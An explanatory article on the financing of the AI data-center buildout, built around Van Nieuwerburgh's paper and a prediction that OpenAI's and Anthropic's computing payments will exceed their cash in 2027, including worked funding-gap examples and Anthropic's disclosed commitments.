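# The prediction that OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments will outrun their cash flows in 2027

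## The paper and the terms needed to follow it

OpenAI and Anthropic will owe more for computing power in 2027 than they generate in cash, according to a prediction based on work by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes its rival Claude. Both are frontier AI firms, which train the most capable AI models. Training these models and running them for customers takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. The two firms mostly rent the chips under multiyear contracts that commit them to very large payments.

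Van Nieuwerburgh is a professor of real estate and of finance at Columbia Business School. His field bears on AI because a data center is a building with a tenant, a lease and usually a great deal of debt. His paper *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) has had three public versions. He presented the first on March 19 in a Princeton webinar, Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026), and dated the written draft March 20. He wrote the second, dated September 4, for the September 24–25 meeting of the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity. The Brookings Papers are a journal and a twice-yearly conference, run by the Brookings Institution in Washington, where academic economists present research on current policy problems. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit that circulates economists' work in progress, issued the third version on October 5 as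 working paper 35865.

### The size of the buildout

Van Nieuwerburgh starts the estimate with a single campus that draws 200 megawatts of electricity, about as much over a year as 170,000 average American households. Cooling and other overheads use a sixth of the power, which leaves roughly 167 megawatts for computing. Each rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws 142 kilowatts, so the site holds about 1,170 racks. The campus costs $8.2 billion in total. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of that, or about two-thirds, the building for $2.2 billion, and the extra substations and power lines for $0.4 billion. At the same rate, a campus of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would cost about $41 billion.

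In the September draft he expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of this capacity by 2032 and a further 118 gigawatts later. The spending that falls between 2025 and 2032 totals $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. In March the same calculation gave $8.2 trillion and 2.8 percent.

| | March draft | September draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | 200 GW by 2032 | 183 GW by 2032, 118 GW later |
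| Cost of one gigawatt | $41 billion, flat | $41 billion in 2025, rising 4 percent a year |
| Growth of GDP before inflation adjustment | 5 percent a year | somewhat under 5 percent |
| Total investment | $8.2 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| Yearly average, share of GDP | 2.8 percent | 3.63 percent |

The total went up although the number of finished gigawatts went down. At a flat $41 billion each, 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion, so about $2.8 trillion of the September figure has to come from rising costs and early work on campuses that open after 2032. If the spending ran evenly over the eight years, costs rising 4 percent a year would account for roughly $1.1 trillion of that and the later campuses for the other $1.7 trillion. This rough split suggests that a good part of the increase is money for projects still far from having a tenant or a power connection.

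The growth assumption matters much less. Van Nieuwerburgh discussed the alternatives with Aaron Klein on the Brookings podcast, *The $10 trillion question*. According to a Chinese transcript by 许, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, he said that growth of 5 percent a year would bring the share down to about 3.5 percent of GDP. Even if output grew 4 percent a year after inflation, an extraordinary boom, the share would fall only to about 3 percent.

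Klein also asked why a campus should cost more each year when computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Van Nieuwerburgh answered that he measures data centers by the electricity they draw, and a better chip does more computing with the same electricity. The price of each calculation falls, but a rack of the newest chips can still get more expensive. Cheaper calculations also lead people to run many more of them, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. He therefore assumes that demand for computing will grow about fast enough to absorb what better chips save. That is a reasonable guess given the last few years, but OpenAI and Anthropic assume the same thing when they sign contracts for capacity years ahead, so the $10.3 trillion figure isn't independent evidence that they are right.

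As a share of GDP, the projected buildout would be larger than any earlier American infrastructure boom. In the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh put railroad investment at 2.2 percent of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, highways and telecommunications at 1.1 percent each, canals at 0.66 percent and electrification at 0.5 percent. These figures are less certain than the ranking. His March draft put electrification at 1.1 percent and highways at 1.6 percent, and he warned Klein that the historical series are not fully comparable and that railroad investment passed 4 percent in some years.

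In *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, a report for the news site Axios, Brown (2026) cites the paper's figure for the revenue all this equipment would have to generate for investors to earn a 10 percent return: $3.7 trillion a year within six years, or roughly 9 percent of GDP.

### Who pays for the campuses

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have done most of the building so far. These companies, the largest cloud and data-center operators, are called hyperscalers.

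Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. If a cloud company pays $1 billion for servers this year, its capex this year includes the full $1 billion, but it deducts the cost from its profits over the several years it uses the servers.

Operating cash flow is the cash a company receives from customers minus the cash it pays to run the business, before any capex. If a cloud company collects $100 billion and pays $60 billion in running costs such as staff, electricity and taxes, its operating cash flow is $40 billion. If it then spends $50 billion on new data centers, it has to get the other $10 billion from savings, lenders or shareholders.

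The five hyperscalers are now in roughly that position. Their combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The hyperscalers therefore rely more and more on outside money from developers who build a campus and lease it out, private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks), and special-purpose vehicles (separate companies set up to own one project and borrow against it). Van Nieuwerburgh uses Meta's Hyperion campus as his worked example of such a vehicle. He also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' expansion needs through 2028.

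His main argument is that these arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk." A hyperscaler's own balance sheet can show little debt while the project it rents carries a lot, and it may be hard to identify who will lose money if the hyperscaler leaves. In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had described the same move from cash flow to debt in *Financing the AI boom* (2026). They rated the dangers to financial stability as moderate and thought the boom's survival depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations.

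Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters before the conference that "sooner or later, we're going to have oversupply," according to Brown. He sees no reason why data centers should be exempt from the cycle that other real estate goes through. But he does not call the boom a bubble, and his March draft says it would be premature to conclude that AI finance threatens the financial system as past credit booms did.

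### How a frontier AI firm rents computing power

Lenders who provide tens of billions of dollars against a data center want to know that the tenant will still be paying in fifteen years. Hyperscalers have investment-grade credit ratings, meaning that rating agencies judge them unlikely to default. As of Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit ratings and, in his view, could not have supported large-scale infrastructure financing on their own.

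In the usual arrangement, a hyperscaler builds a campus, or a developer builds one and borrows against the hyperscaler's promise to lease it. The hyperscaler fills the campus with chips and sells computing power to a frontier AI firm under a long contract. Specialist cloud firms, which mainly rent out AI chips, sell capacity in a similar way. The frontier AI firm gets its computing power without buying the campus, and the lender can rely on a stronger company's credit. Van Nieuwerburgh describes this as renting the hyperscalers' balance sheets.

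The financially stronger company in a deal can be someone other than the landlord. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, describes a case in which Google and the chip company Broadcom help Anthropic obtain systems built on Google's AI chips. A long lease fixes what Anthropic must pay and when, but investors can't be sure Anthropic will have the money, because its revenue has grown very fast and over a short time. Google and Broadcom have longer histories and more varied sources of cash, and both gain when more of these chips are used. Their involvement gives investors a reason to lend on better terms.

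Anthropic has since listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, on November 19, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). At $41 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about two one-gigawatt campuses.

### What the firms have promised to pay

A purchase commitment is a contractual promise to pay for computing power or equipment in future years. For example, an invented AI firm might sign a contract in 2026 for $50 billion of computing over five years, with $2 billion due in 2026, $6 billion in 2027, and $14 billion in each of the three years after that. Its purchase commitment is $50 billion, but its bill for 2027 is $6 billion. A prediction about 2027 depends on that year's bill rather than the total, which is the number headlines tend to give.

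Payments under real contracts often rise this way. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *The AI Boom’s Hidden Payment Schedule* compares the early part of the contracts signed in 2025 and 2026 to a teaser period, because much of the cash isn't due until 2027 and 2028, when the capacity goes live.

Many of these promises are also take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. If the invented firm's customers need only half of its computing in 2028, the firm still owes $14 billion that year. An ordinary cloud customer who pays by the hour would switch off half the machines and pay half as much.

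The seller records the same promise as backlog, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter hostile to the AI boom, puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing commitments at $1.1 trillion and estimates that they make up about half of the backlog of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Even if that estimate is somewhat off, the three companies' future revenue depends heavily on these two customers.

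The most commonly quoted income figure is annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, it can be far higher than the revenue of any actual year. A company that sells $1 billion in January and grows 10 percent a month will sell about $2.9 billion in December. Its annualized revenue is then $34 billion, while its revenue for the year is $21 billion. Both figures are correct, but the company had only the $21 billion to pay that year's bills.

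The last term, the funding gap, is the cash payments due in a period minus the cash received from customers in that period. Savings, new investors or lenders have to cover it. A firm that rents its computing power normally counts the rent as an operating cost, so its operating cash flow is what remains after the rent. Comparing the rent with operating cash flow would therefore subtract the rent twice.

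Suppose that in 2028 the invented firm collects $15 billion from customers and pays $14 billion for computing and $4 billion for everything else. Its customers' cash covers the whole computing bill, but it still has a funding gap of $3 billion. It would be right to predict that this firm would need outside money, but wrong to predict that its computing payments would exceed its customers' cash. The 2027 prediction is easy to state in a way that confuses these two claims.

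### Two claims about two groups of companies

The prediction is also easy to confuse with the paper's best-known cash-flow claim. In the introduction to the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh says that the hyperscalers' combined capex will pass their combined operating cash flow in 2026. The 2027 prediction instead compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's payments for computing power with the cash they bring in. The March draft does not make this prediction and names the two firms only as examples of AI companies without a public credit rating.

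Evidence that hyperscalers' capex will exceed their operating cash flow does little to support the claim that frontier AI firms' commitments will exceed theirs. A hyperscaler in that position still has a business that brings in more cash than it costs to run. It can borrow on good terms, it owns much of what it is buying, and it can order fewer chips next year. A frontier AI firm with a funding gap is short of cash before it has bought any long-lived assets, and a take-or-pay contract leaves it little room to cut spending.

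The one connection between the two claims is that the hyperscalers are building partly for these tenants. The March draft lists the hyperscalers' exposure to a few large AI developers among the risks of the buildout, since trouble at one of those developers could spread through the hyperscaler to whoever financed the campus.

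## Why payments could exceed cash in 2027

In October 2026, the Indian business newspaper Mint reported the 2027 prediction in connection with Van Nieuwerburgh's research. The prediction does not appear in Brown's account of what he told reporters in September, or in EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026), which covers both the September and October versions of the paper. The paper's wording and figures on this point are unconfirmed. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction based on how the contracts work, and its estimates for 2027 come from other people.

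The prediction is also vague. The cash the two firms generate can mean everything customers pay or the much smaller sum left after running costs. And the prediction can come true for OpenAI and Anthropic combined even if one of them has a surplus.

### From signing a contract to paying for it

A gigawatt-scale data center takes 24 to 36 months to build, according to Gradient Flow, so a frontier AI firm has to order computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed this problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In remarks quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *What If We're In An AI Bubble*, he was working out how much computing power to get for 2027, and one option was to assume that revenue would keep growing. *What If We're In An AI Bubble* adds that, according to Amodei, a firm that buys far more than it can sell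 goes bankrupt. But a firm that buys too little has to turn customers away, possibly to its main rival.

OpenAI and Anthropic normally start paying for capacity when the supplier delivers it. Until then, the builder and its lenders carry the cost. Meta's Hyperion campus shows how long that can last, although Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, is a hyperscaler. The project raised $27 billion of debt in October 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh says Meta's first lease starts in 2029, when the site should begin operating. During the wait, a supplier can report a huge backlog while its customer's accounts show hardly any of the cost.

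These intervals only just place the start of the large bills in 2027. If building begins when the contract is signed, capacity ordered in January 2025 opens between January 2027 and January 2028, and capacity ordered in January 2026 opens in 2028 at the earliest. Contracts from 2026 can therefore add to the 2027 bill only if the supplier had already started building or had spare chips. Some suppliers presumably had, since Amodei was still deciding how much capacity to have in 2027 in February 2026. Even so, the 2028 bill could easily be larger than the 2027 bill.

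Payments in 2027 also depend on when capacity opens. Under a hypothetical five-year contract for $12 billion a year, a firm would pay $9 billion in 2027 if the capacity opened on April 1, and $3 billion if it opened on October 1. The delay would cut 2027 payments by $6 billion but leave the total commitment unchanged, because the five years would also end six months later.

Delays of this kind are quite likely. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft lists slow grid connections, local opposition and chip shortages among the risks to the buildout. A late opening would reduce the firm's bill, but it would also reduce the income the firm expected from the new capacity, so the funding gap would shrink by less than the bill.

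Suppliers sell AI computing mainly through long take-or-pay contracts, according to Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom* ("neoclouds" are specialist cloud firms). SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* gives five years as the most common term. Suppliers need these terms to borrow. A specialist cloud firm can't buy chips without a loan, and it can't get the loan until a customer has signed. The loan is in effect made against the customer's promise, so the supplier has little freedom to release the customer from it.

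In the earlier cloud era, large customers usually paid such bills with money from an established business. Gradient Flow points out that the biggest commitments now depend increasingly on sales and fundraising that have yet to happen. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a paper on the website of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes a similar pattern in the lending, a growing part of which relies on long-term commitments and expected cash as well as cash already coming in.

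Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers make no comparable commitment. A subscriber can cancel, and a business that pays by use can use the model less or switch to a competitor. Anthropic moved further toward charging by use on April 4, 2026, because its flat fees could not support customers who ran AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) around the clock.

RealClearMarkets' *AI's 'Horrible Economics' Aren't the Problem, But the Plumbing Might Be* (2026) defends the pricing change as the correction of a mistake, since some users had been costing the two firms ten to fifty times their fees. This is a fair defense, and the change should help Anthropic's finances. But it also ties revenue more closely to customers' monthly usage, while the computing bill stays fixed for years. Under a take-or-pay contract, losing an unprofitable heavy user saves little money unless the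 firm has another use for the chips.

Payment on delivery and take-or-pay are common terms in these contracts, and construction normally takes two to three years. The claim about 2027 also depends on forecasts that the sites will open close to schedule and that sales will not keep up with the bills. It also assumes that suppliers will insist on the original terms, which they may not do if the alternative is a bankrupt tenant.

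### The funding gap over three years

The funding gap can be written as a formula. Let C be the computing payments due in a year, O the other running costs, K any equipment purchases and debt repayments, and R the cash received from customers. The funding gap G is then:

G = C + O + K − R

If G is negative, the firm has a surplus.

The invented AI firm with the $50 billion contract shows how payments can exceed cash even while sales are booming. The table covers three years, with figures in billions of dollars. K is zero throughout because the firm rents everything and has no debt.

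| Invented firm | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing payments (C) | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Other running costs (O) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cash from customers (R) | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Operating cash flow (R − C − O) | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Funding gap (G) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cash from customers if sales grow more slowly | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Funding gap if sales grow more slowly | 0 | 2 | 8 |

In the main case, sales double in 2027 and nearly double again in 2028. The firm still goes from breaking even to needing $3 billion, because its computing bill grows sevenfold over those two years.

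In the slower case, sales still grow quickly, by 75 percent in 2027 and 43 percent in 2028, but the 2028 gap is $8 billion and the computing bill alone exceeds sales. If the firm could cut its computing in line with the weaker sales, it would pay about $9.3 billion for computing instead of $14 billion, and the gap would be $3.3 billion. The take-or-pay terms therefore account for more than half of the $8 billion gap.

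This is the best argument for the prediction. It only requires sales to grow more slowly than the firms assumed when they signed their commitments, which could happen even if no one loses interest in AI.

### Counting the computing bill twice

Operating cash flow already includes a firm's computing payments. The invented firm's operating cash flow in 2028 is −$3 billion, so its shortfall is $3 billion. Someone who has heard that commitments will exceed cash flow might subtract the $14 billion of computing payments a second time and get a shortfall of $17 billion.

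The mistake can make a healthy company look insolvent. Suppose another invented firm collects $100 billion from customers and pays $40 billion for computing and $30 billion for everything else. It has paid every bill and has $30 billion left over, which is its operating cash flow. Its computing payments are larger than that, so the prediction, read literally, is true of this firm.

Computing payments exceed operating cash flow when C > R − C − O, or 2C + O > R. A firm has a funding gap when C + O + K > R. The literal test therefore counts C twice and omits K. The error can be very large for a frontier AI firm, which spends so much of its money on computing.

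Comparing capex with operating cash flow makes sense for hyperscalers because subtracting one from the other counts each dollar once. OpenAI and Anthropic are tenants, so their costs appear in a different part of the accounts, and the same comparison could count those costs twice.

The correct way to forecast from operating cash flow is to start with this year's figure and adjust it for the changes. The invented firm's operating cash flow in 2027 is −$1 billion. In 2028 its customers pay $7 billion more, its computing costs $8 billion more and everything else costs $1 billion more, so its operating cash flow is −1 + 7 − 8 − 1 = −$3 billion. Only the increase in the computing bill should be subtracted, because the starting figure already includes the 2027 bill.

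Some payments for computing do fall outside operating cash flow. American accounting rules treat certain long leases, called finance leases, much like purchases on credit, and the company reports most of each payment as repayment of debt. Those repayments belong in K, so it is correct to subtract them from operating cash flow. Testing the prediction carefully therefore requires knowing both the size of each firm's contracts and how the firm accounts for them.

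### Groundbreaker's estimate for OpenAI

The best-known estimate of the payments due in 2027 is *The Teaser Period*, published on August 20, 2026, by a newsletter writer under the pen name Groundbreaker. It argued that trillions of dollars of signed computing commitments would come due in 2027 and 2028. According to the key figures in JRT Studio's *Thoughts On The AI Reset Wall*, OpenAI would spend $37 billion on computing in 2026 and $132 billion in 2027.

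According to Gradient Flow, the computing OpenAI has committed to buy would peak in 2027 at more than 200 percent of revenue under the company's own revenue plan. To bring that ratio down to 100 percent, revenue would have to grow by about 217 percent a year from 2025 to 2027, more than tripling each year. Without new capital, OpenAI would run out of cash in the first quarter of 2027. Between 2026 and 2030, its revenue would fall about $375 billion short of covering its computing costs. Including the rest of the business, it would need roughly $400 billion to $500 billion in outside funding.

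Gradient Flow's and JRT Studio's articles are both commentaries on Groundbreaker's. All three newsletters present the same set of estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Groundbreaker's arithmetic is consistent. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper hosted by Vanderbilt University, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion. If that grew 217 percent a year for two years, it would reach about $131 billion, almost exactly the estimated computing bill of $132 billion. The estimate could still be wrong because, as JRT Studio notes, OpenAI isn't a public company, so the figure is a guess, though probably on the low side.

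JRT Studio describes a gap of about $90 billion, which is the $132 billion computing bill minus the $40 billion of annualized revenue that Bloomberg had most recently reported for OpenAI. This compares next year's bill with this year's revenue, so it assumes no growth. A computing bill of more than 200 percent of revenue implies that OpenAI plans for revenue of less than $66 billion in 2027. On that plan, the computing bill alone would exceed revenue by at least $66 billion, before OpenAI had paid any staff. A range of roughly $66 billion to $92 billion therefore seems a fairer reading of the estimated gap than a single figure of $90 billion.

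Groundbreaker's ratio avoids the double-counting problem because it compares computing with revenue. Groundbreaker's claim is also far stronger than saying that OpenAI will have a funding gap. *After the AI Crash* reports that OpenAI's own financial expectations suggest negative cash flow until 2030. If so, a funding gap in 2027 is part of OpenAI's plan, and predicting one takes no special insight. Groundbreaker adds the possibility that revenue from OpenAI's customers will cover less than half of its computing bill.

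The prediction is about both firms, but the estimate includes much less information about Anthropic. JRT Studio expects Anthropic's computing costs to jump next year too, without giving a figure.

According to Gradient Flow, a firm in this position has three options under a take-or-pay contract. It can raise more money, as Anthropic did with its share sale in November. It can sublease capacity it doesn't need, though how well this works depends on whether its rivals have too few chips or too many. Or it can renegotiate, which Gradient Flow considers the option to watch. The two sides could describe a delay as "capacity rephasing" and a price cut as a new partnership, so no default would be reported. JRT Studio suggests that a hyperscaler could also waive part of the bill in exchange for shares.

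Renegotiation makes the prediction hard to check. If a supplier agrees in early 2027 to postpone $20 billion of that year's payments, the firm's commitments for 2027 fall by $20 billion. The prediction might then be judged false, even if the firm sought the delay because it didn't have enough cash to pay.

### The comparison with mortgage resets

Groundbreaker bases its case on an analogy with the American housing crash. In the mid-2000s, many people with poor credit took out mortgages with a low fixed rate for the first two years. After that the rate reset, and the monthly payment went up by 30 to 50 percent. The loans performed well at first because the higher payments hadn't started. Roughly $1 trillion of adjustable-rate mortgages were due to reset during 2007 and 2008. In March 2007 the bank Credit Suisse published a chart of the reset schedule that circulated widely among traders.

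Paying every bill during an easy period is weak evidence that a company will keep paying afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic may have met every bill so far, but if most of the capacity they have committed to has yet to open, we can't infer much from that about 2027.

The economist Dean Baker liked the comparison at first, but in *The Timing of the AI Bubble Burst and the Subprime Collapse* (2026) he points out that lenders had already issued hundreds of billions of dollars of these mortgages in 2004 and 2005. The same chart drawn in those years would have shown a slightly smaller but still ominous wall of resets in 2005 or 2006, yet the crash didn't come then. A schedule of rising payments therefore doesn't show when a collapse will happen.

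The earlier borrowers got through largely because house prices were still rising, so they could refinance or sell. New capital could help AI firms in the same way. As long as investors value the companies highly, a firm can pay a very large bill by selling shares. The danger comes if a large bill is due when investors are nervous. The payment schedule helps predict when large bills will be due, but not how investors will feel at the time.

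The analogy has other weaknesses, and not all of them favor the AI firms:

- A homeowner whose payment went up got nothing extra for the money. When an AI firm's payment goes up, it gets new chips, and it can sell what they produce.
- The size of the jump is very different. A mortgage payment rose by at most half, while Groundbreaker's estimate has OpenAI's computing bill rising to more than three and a half times its previous level in a single year.
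- A mortgage reset on a fixed date. A data center opens when the builders finish it and the power company connects it.
- Millions of borrowers owed money through layers of securities, and it was often hard to find anyone with the authority to change a loan. OpenAI and Anthropic deal directly with a small number of suppliers, who would lose a great deal if either firm failed.

The last difference makes a sudden wave of defaults less likely than in 2007. It also means trouble at one firm would affect its suppliers at once, because each firm is such a large customer.

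### Van Nieuwerburgh's own caveats

Van Nieuwerburgh is more cautious than the newsletter writers. In the October podcast, Aaron Klein compared AI financing with the bank-sponsored funds that helped cause the 2008 crisis. Those funds held long-term mortgages but borrowed for short periods, so they collapsed when lenders stopped renewing the loans. According to 许, Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged similarities but said that AI projects mostly use long-term debt to pay for long-term assets. Lenders to a project like Hyperion can't demand their money back because of one bad quarter.

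Van Nieuwerburgh's point makes a sudden run by lenders less likely, which is reassuring about the projects but less so about the tenants. A frontier AI firm that owes more than it earns still has to find new money every year, however long its landlord's loans last.

In the podcast, too, he did not go as far as calling AI a bubble or a threat to the whole financial system. His preliminary count, as 许 reports it, is that investors have bought about $1.4 trillion of debt in structures of this kind, and that banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. He doesn't know whether a downturn would look like 2001, when technology stocks crashed and the banks were fine, or like 2008, when the banks were damaged and credit dried up for everyone. He thinks nobody has yet developed the measurements needed to tell.

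In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh also describes a hopeful case in which demand stays strong, models keep improving and data centers run close to full, which would give their owners steady income. The take-or-pay terms would then hardly matter to a frontier AI firm, because it would be using everything it had agreed to buy.

His investment totals also describe plans. EconoTimes explains that the paper models projects companies intend to build, whether or not they have the money, and counts only half of the reported capacity that has no completion date. The October version lowered the total from $10.3 trillion to nearly $9 trillion but raised the capacity finished by 2032 from 183 to 188 gigawatts, and neither version explains the change. Because the total changed by more than $1 trillion in a month, it is a poor basis for calculating what two tenants will owe in a single year. That calculation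 has to start from the tenants' own contracts and accounts.

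## What the companies' accounts show

Of the two companies, only Anthropic has published its accounts. On October 26, 2026, it filed a registration statement, the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It amended the document on November 2 to add third-quarter results, and again on November 10. The quarterly figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But people who buy the shares can sue Anthropic if the statement misstates its finances, so these figures are much better evidence than a newsletter's estimate.

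### Anthropic's payment schedule

In the November 2 version, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion falls before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

With only those totals, a first estimate can assume equal payments. Anthropic would then owe about $26 billion in each of the 17 quarters from October 2026 to the end of 2030. That is about 1.55 times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, and it would make the 2027 prediction look very safe.

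But Anthropic also disclosed that it owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. That is about $17.5 billion a quarter, only slightly more than third-quarter revenue. Because the payments rise over time, an average that runs to 2030 overstates what Anthropic owes in 2027.

The November 10 amendment raised all three figures a little. Ward (2026), in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, gives the new total as $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Subtracting one from another gives this schedule:

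| Period | Payments | Average per quarter | Compared with third-quarter revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $17.7 billion | 1.04 times |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $29.3 billion | 1.73 times |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $7.5 billion | 0.44 times |

The low average after 2030 only reflects the contracts Anthropic has signed so far. It will presumably sign more.

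The first row starts three months before calendar 2027, so the 2027 bill has to be estimated. If payments stay at $17.7 billion a quarter through September 2027 and then jump to $29.3 billion, the bill would be about $82 billion. If they instead rise by about $1.4 billion every quarter, which also matches both totals, it would be about $76 billion. A range of $75 billion to $85 billion therefore seems reasonable, compared with the $106 billion that equal quarterly payments would give.

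New contracts shouldn't change this range much. Anthropic typically secures capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (Mercer, 2026). With that lead time, capacity it ordered in the first half of 2026 arrives during 2027, and most of what it orders from now on arrives in 2028 or later.

The schedule also suggests that later years will be harder than 2027. If payments rise steadily, they will reach about $142 billion in 2030. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes from the full October filing that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. That looks right for the end of the decade, but Anthropic needs much less revenue in 2027.

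### How firm the commitments are

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in payments, or 24 percent, comes from arrangements that Anthropic or its supplier can terminate, or that begin only if certain conditions are met.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI computing, shows how much an exit right can matter. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The contract costs $15 billion in 2027, but if Anthropic gave notice on January 1, it would owe only about $3.75 billion for that year. Anthropic is therefore never committed to more than about three months' payments, even though a headline total would include the full $45 billion.

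Most of the other contracts are stricter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, finds that seven infrastructure contracts in the October filing total $630 billion, of which $441 billion, or 70 percent, is non-cancellable.

The total excludes Anthropic's computing arrangements with no fixed price, under which it expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity. Spread evenly through 2045, those payments would add less than $10 billion to 2027 costs. They could add considerably more if most of the capacity arrives early.

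*Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's backlog, the purchases its customers have committed to, was about $10.8 billion in June 2026. That is about 15 percent of what the company owes its suppliers in the 12 months after September. Customers who pay by use supplied 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

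Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expected sales to fall short of the plan only about one time in ten. This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't check the forecast, and Anthropic has since signed large contracts, including the one with SpaceX.

### Why the published totals differ

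Reports in the autumn of 2026 gave at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments, from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The totals differ mostly because they count different things, not because Anthropic doubled its commitments in two months. The lowest two cover selected cloud contracts, while the highest two add leases, equipment and deals that Anthropic signed after September.

| Total | What it covers |
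| --- | --- |
| At least $518 billion | Six partners over about ten years, from a confidential September draft |
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing, from the October 26 filing |
| $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts and equipment leases, as Tully adds them up |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of computing chips, as Herrera and Kahn report |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including later deals, from the November 2 filing |
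| $900.9 billion | The same measure on November 10 |

The first figure comes from a Reuters report that the broadcaster KSL republished as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Mercer notes that this figure covers a shorter period than the November total, so the difference between them isn't growth.

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and they differ by $5.5 billion. Some of the other differences still reflect real changes in the commitments. Rijo reports that the commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first two public filings.

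The suppliers' filings provide a partial check on these numbers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings to the same regulator. It found eighteen business relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. For example, the cloud company Akamai disclosed a seven-year contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Anthropic may have included the contract in the $900.9 billion total without naming the supplier, but outsiders can't reconstruct that total from individual contracts.

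### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, but operating expenses grew by $6.9 billion, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which currently costs much more than computing under its multiyear contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Those charges involved no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

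Anthropic's preferred measure, adjusted operating income, also excludes share-based pay. It was $2.46 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the margin fell from 19 percent of revenue to 15 percent, mostly because of the expensive short-term computing.

The short-term purchases complicate the prediction because they suggest that Anthropic had too little capacity under contract in the summer of 2026, the opposite of the problem that take-or-pay contracts create. Anthropic expects its new long-term capacity to replace some of this short-term computing at a lower price. Part of the $70.7 billion will therefore replace existing spending, so adding the whole amount to third-quarter costs would count some spending twice.

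### Why the $23.3 billion net loss isn't cash

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss. Nearly all of the difference comes from convertible notes.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can take ten shares instead of being repaid. At $10 a share, the note is worth about $100. If the share price rises to $30, the ten shares are worth $300, and so is the note.

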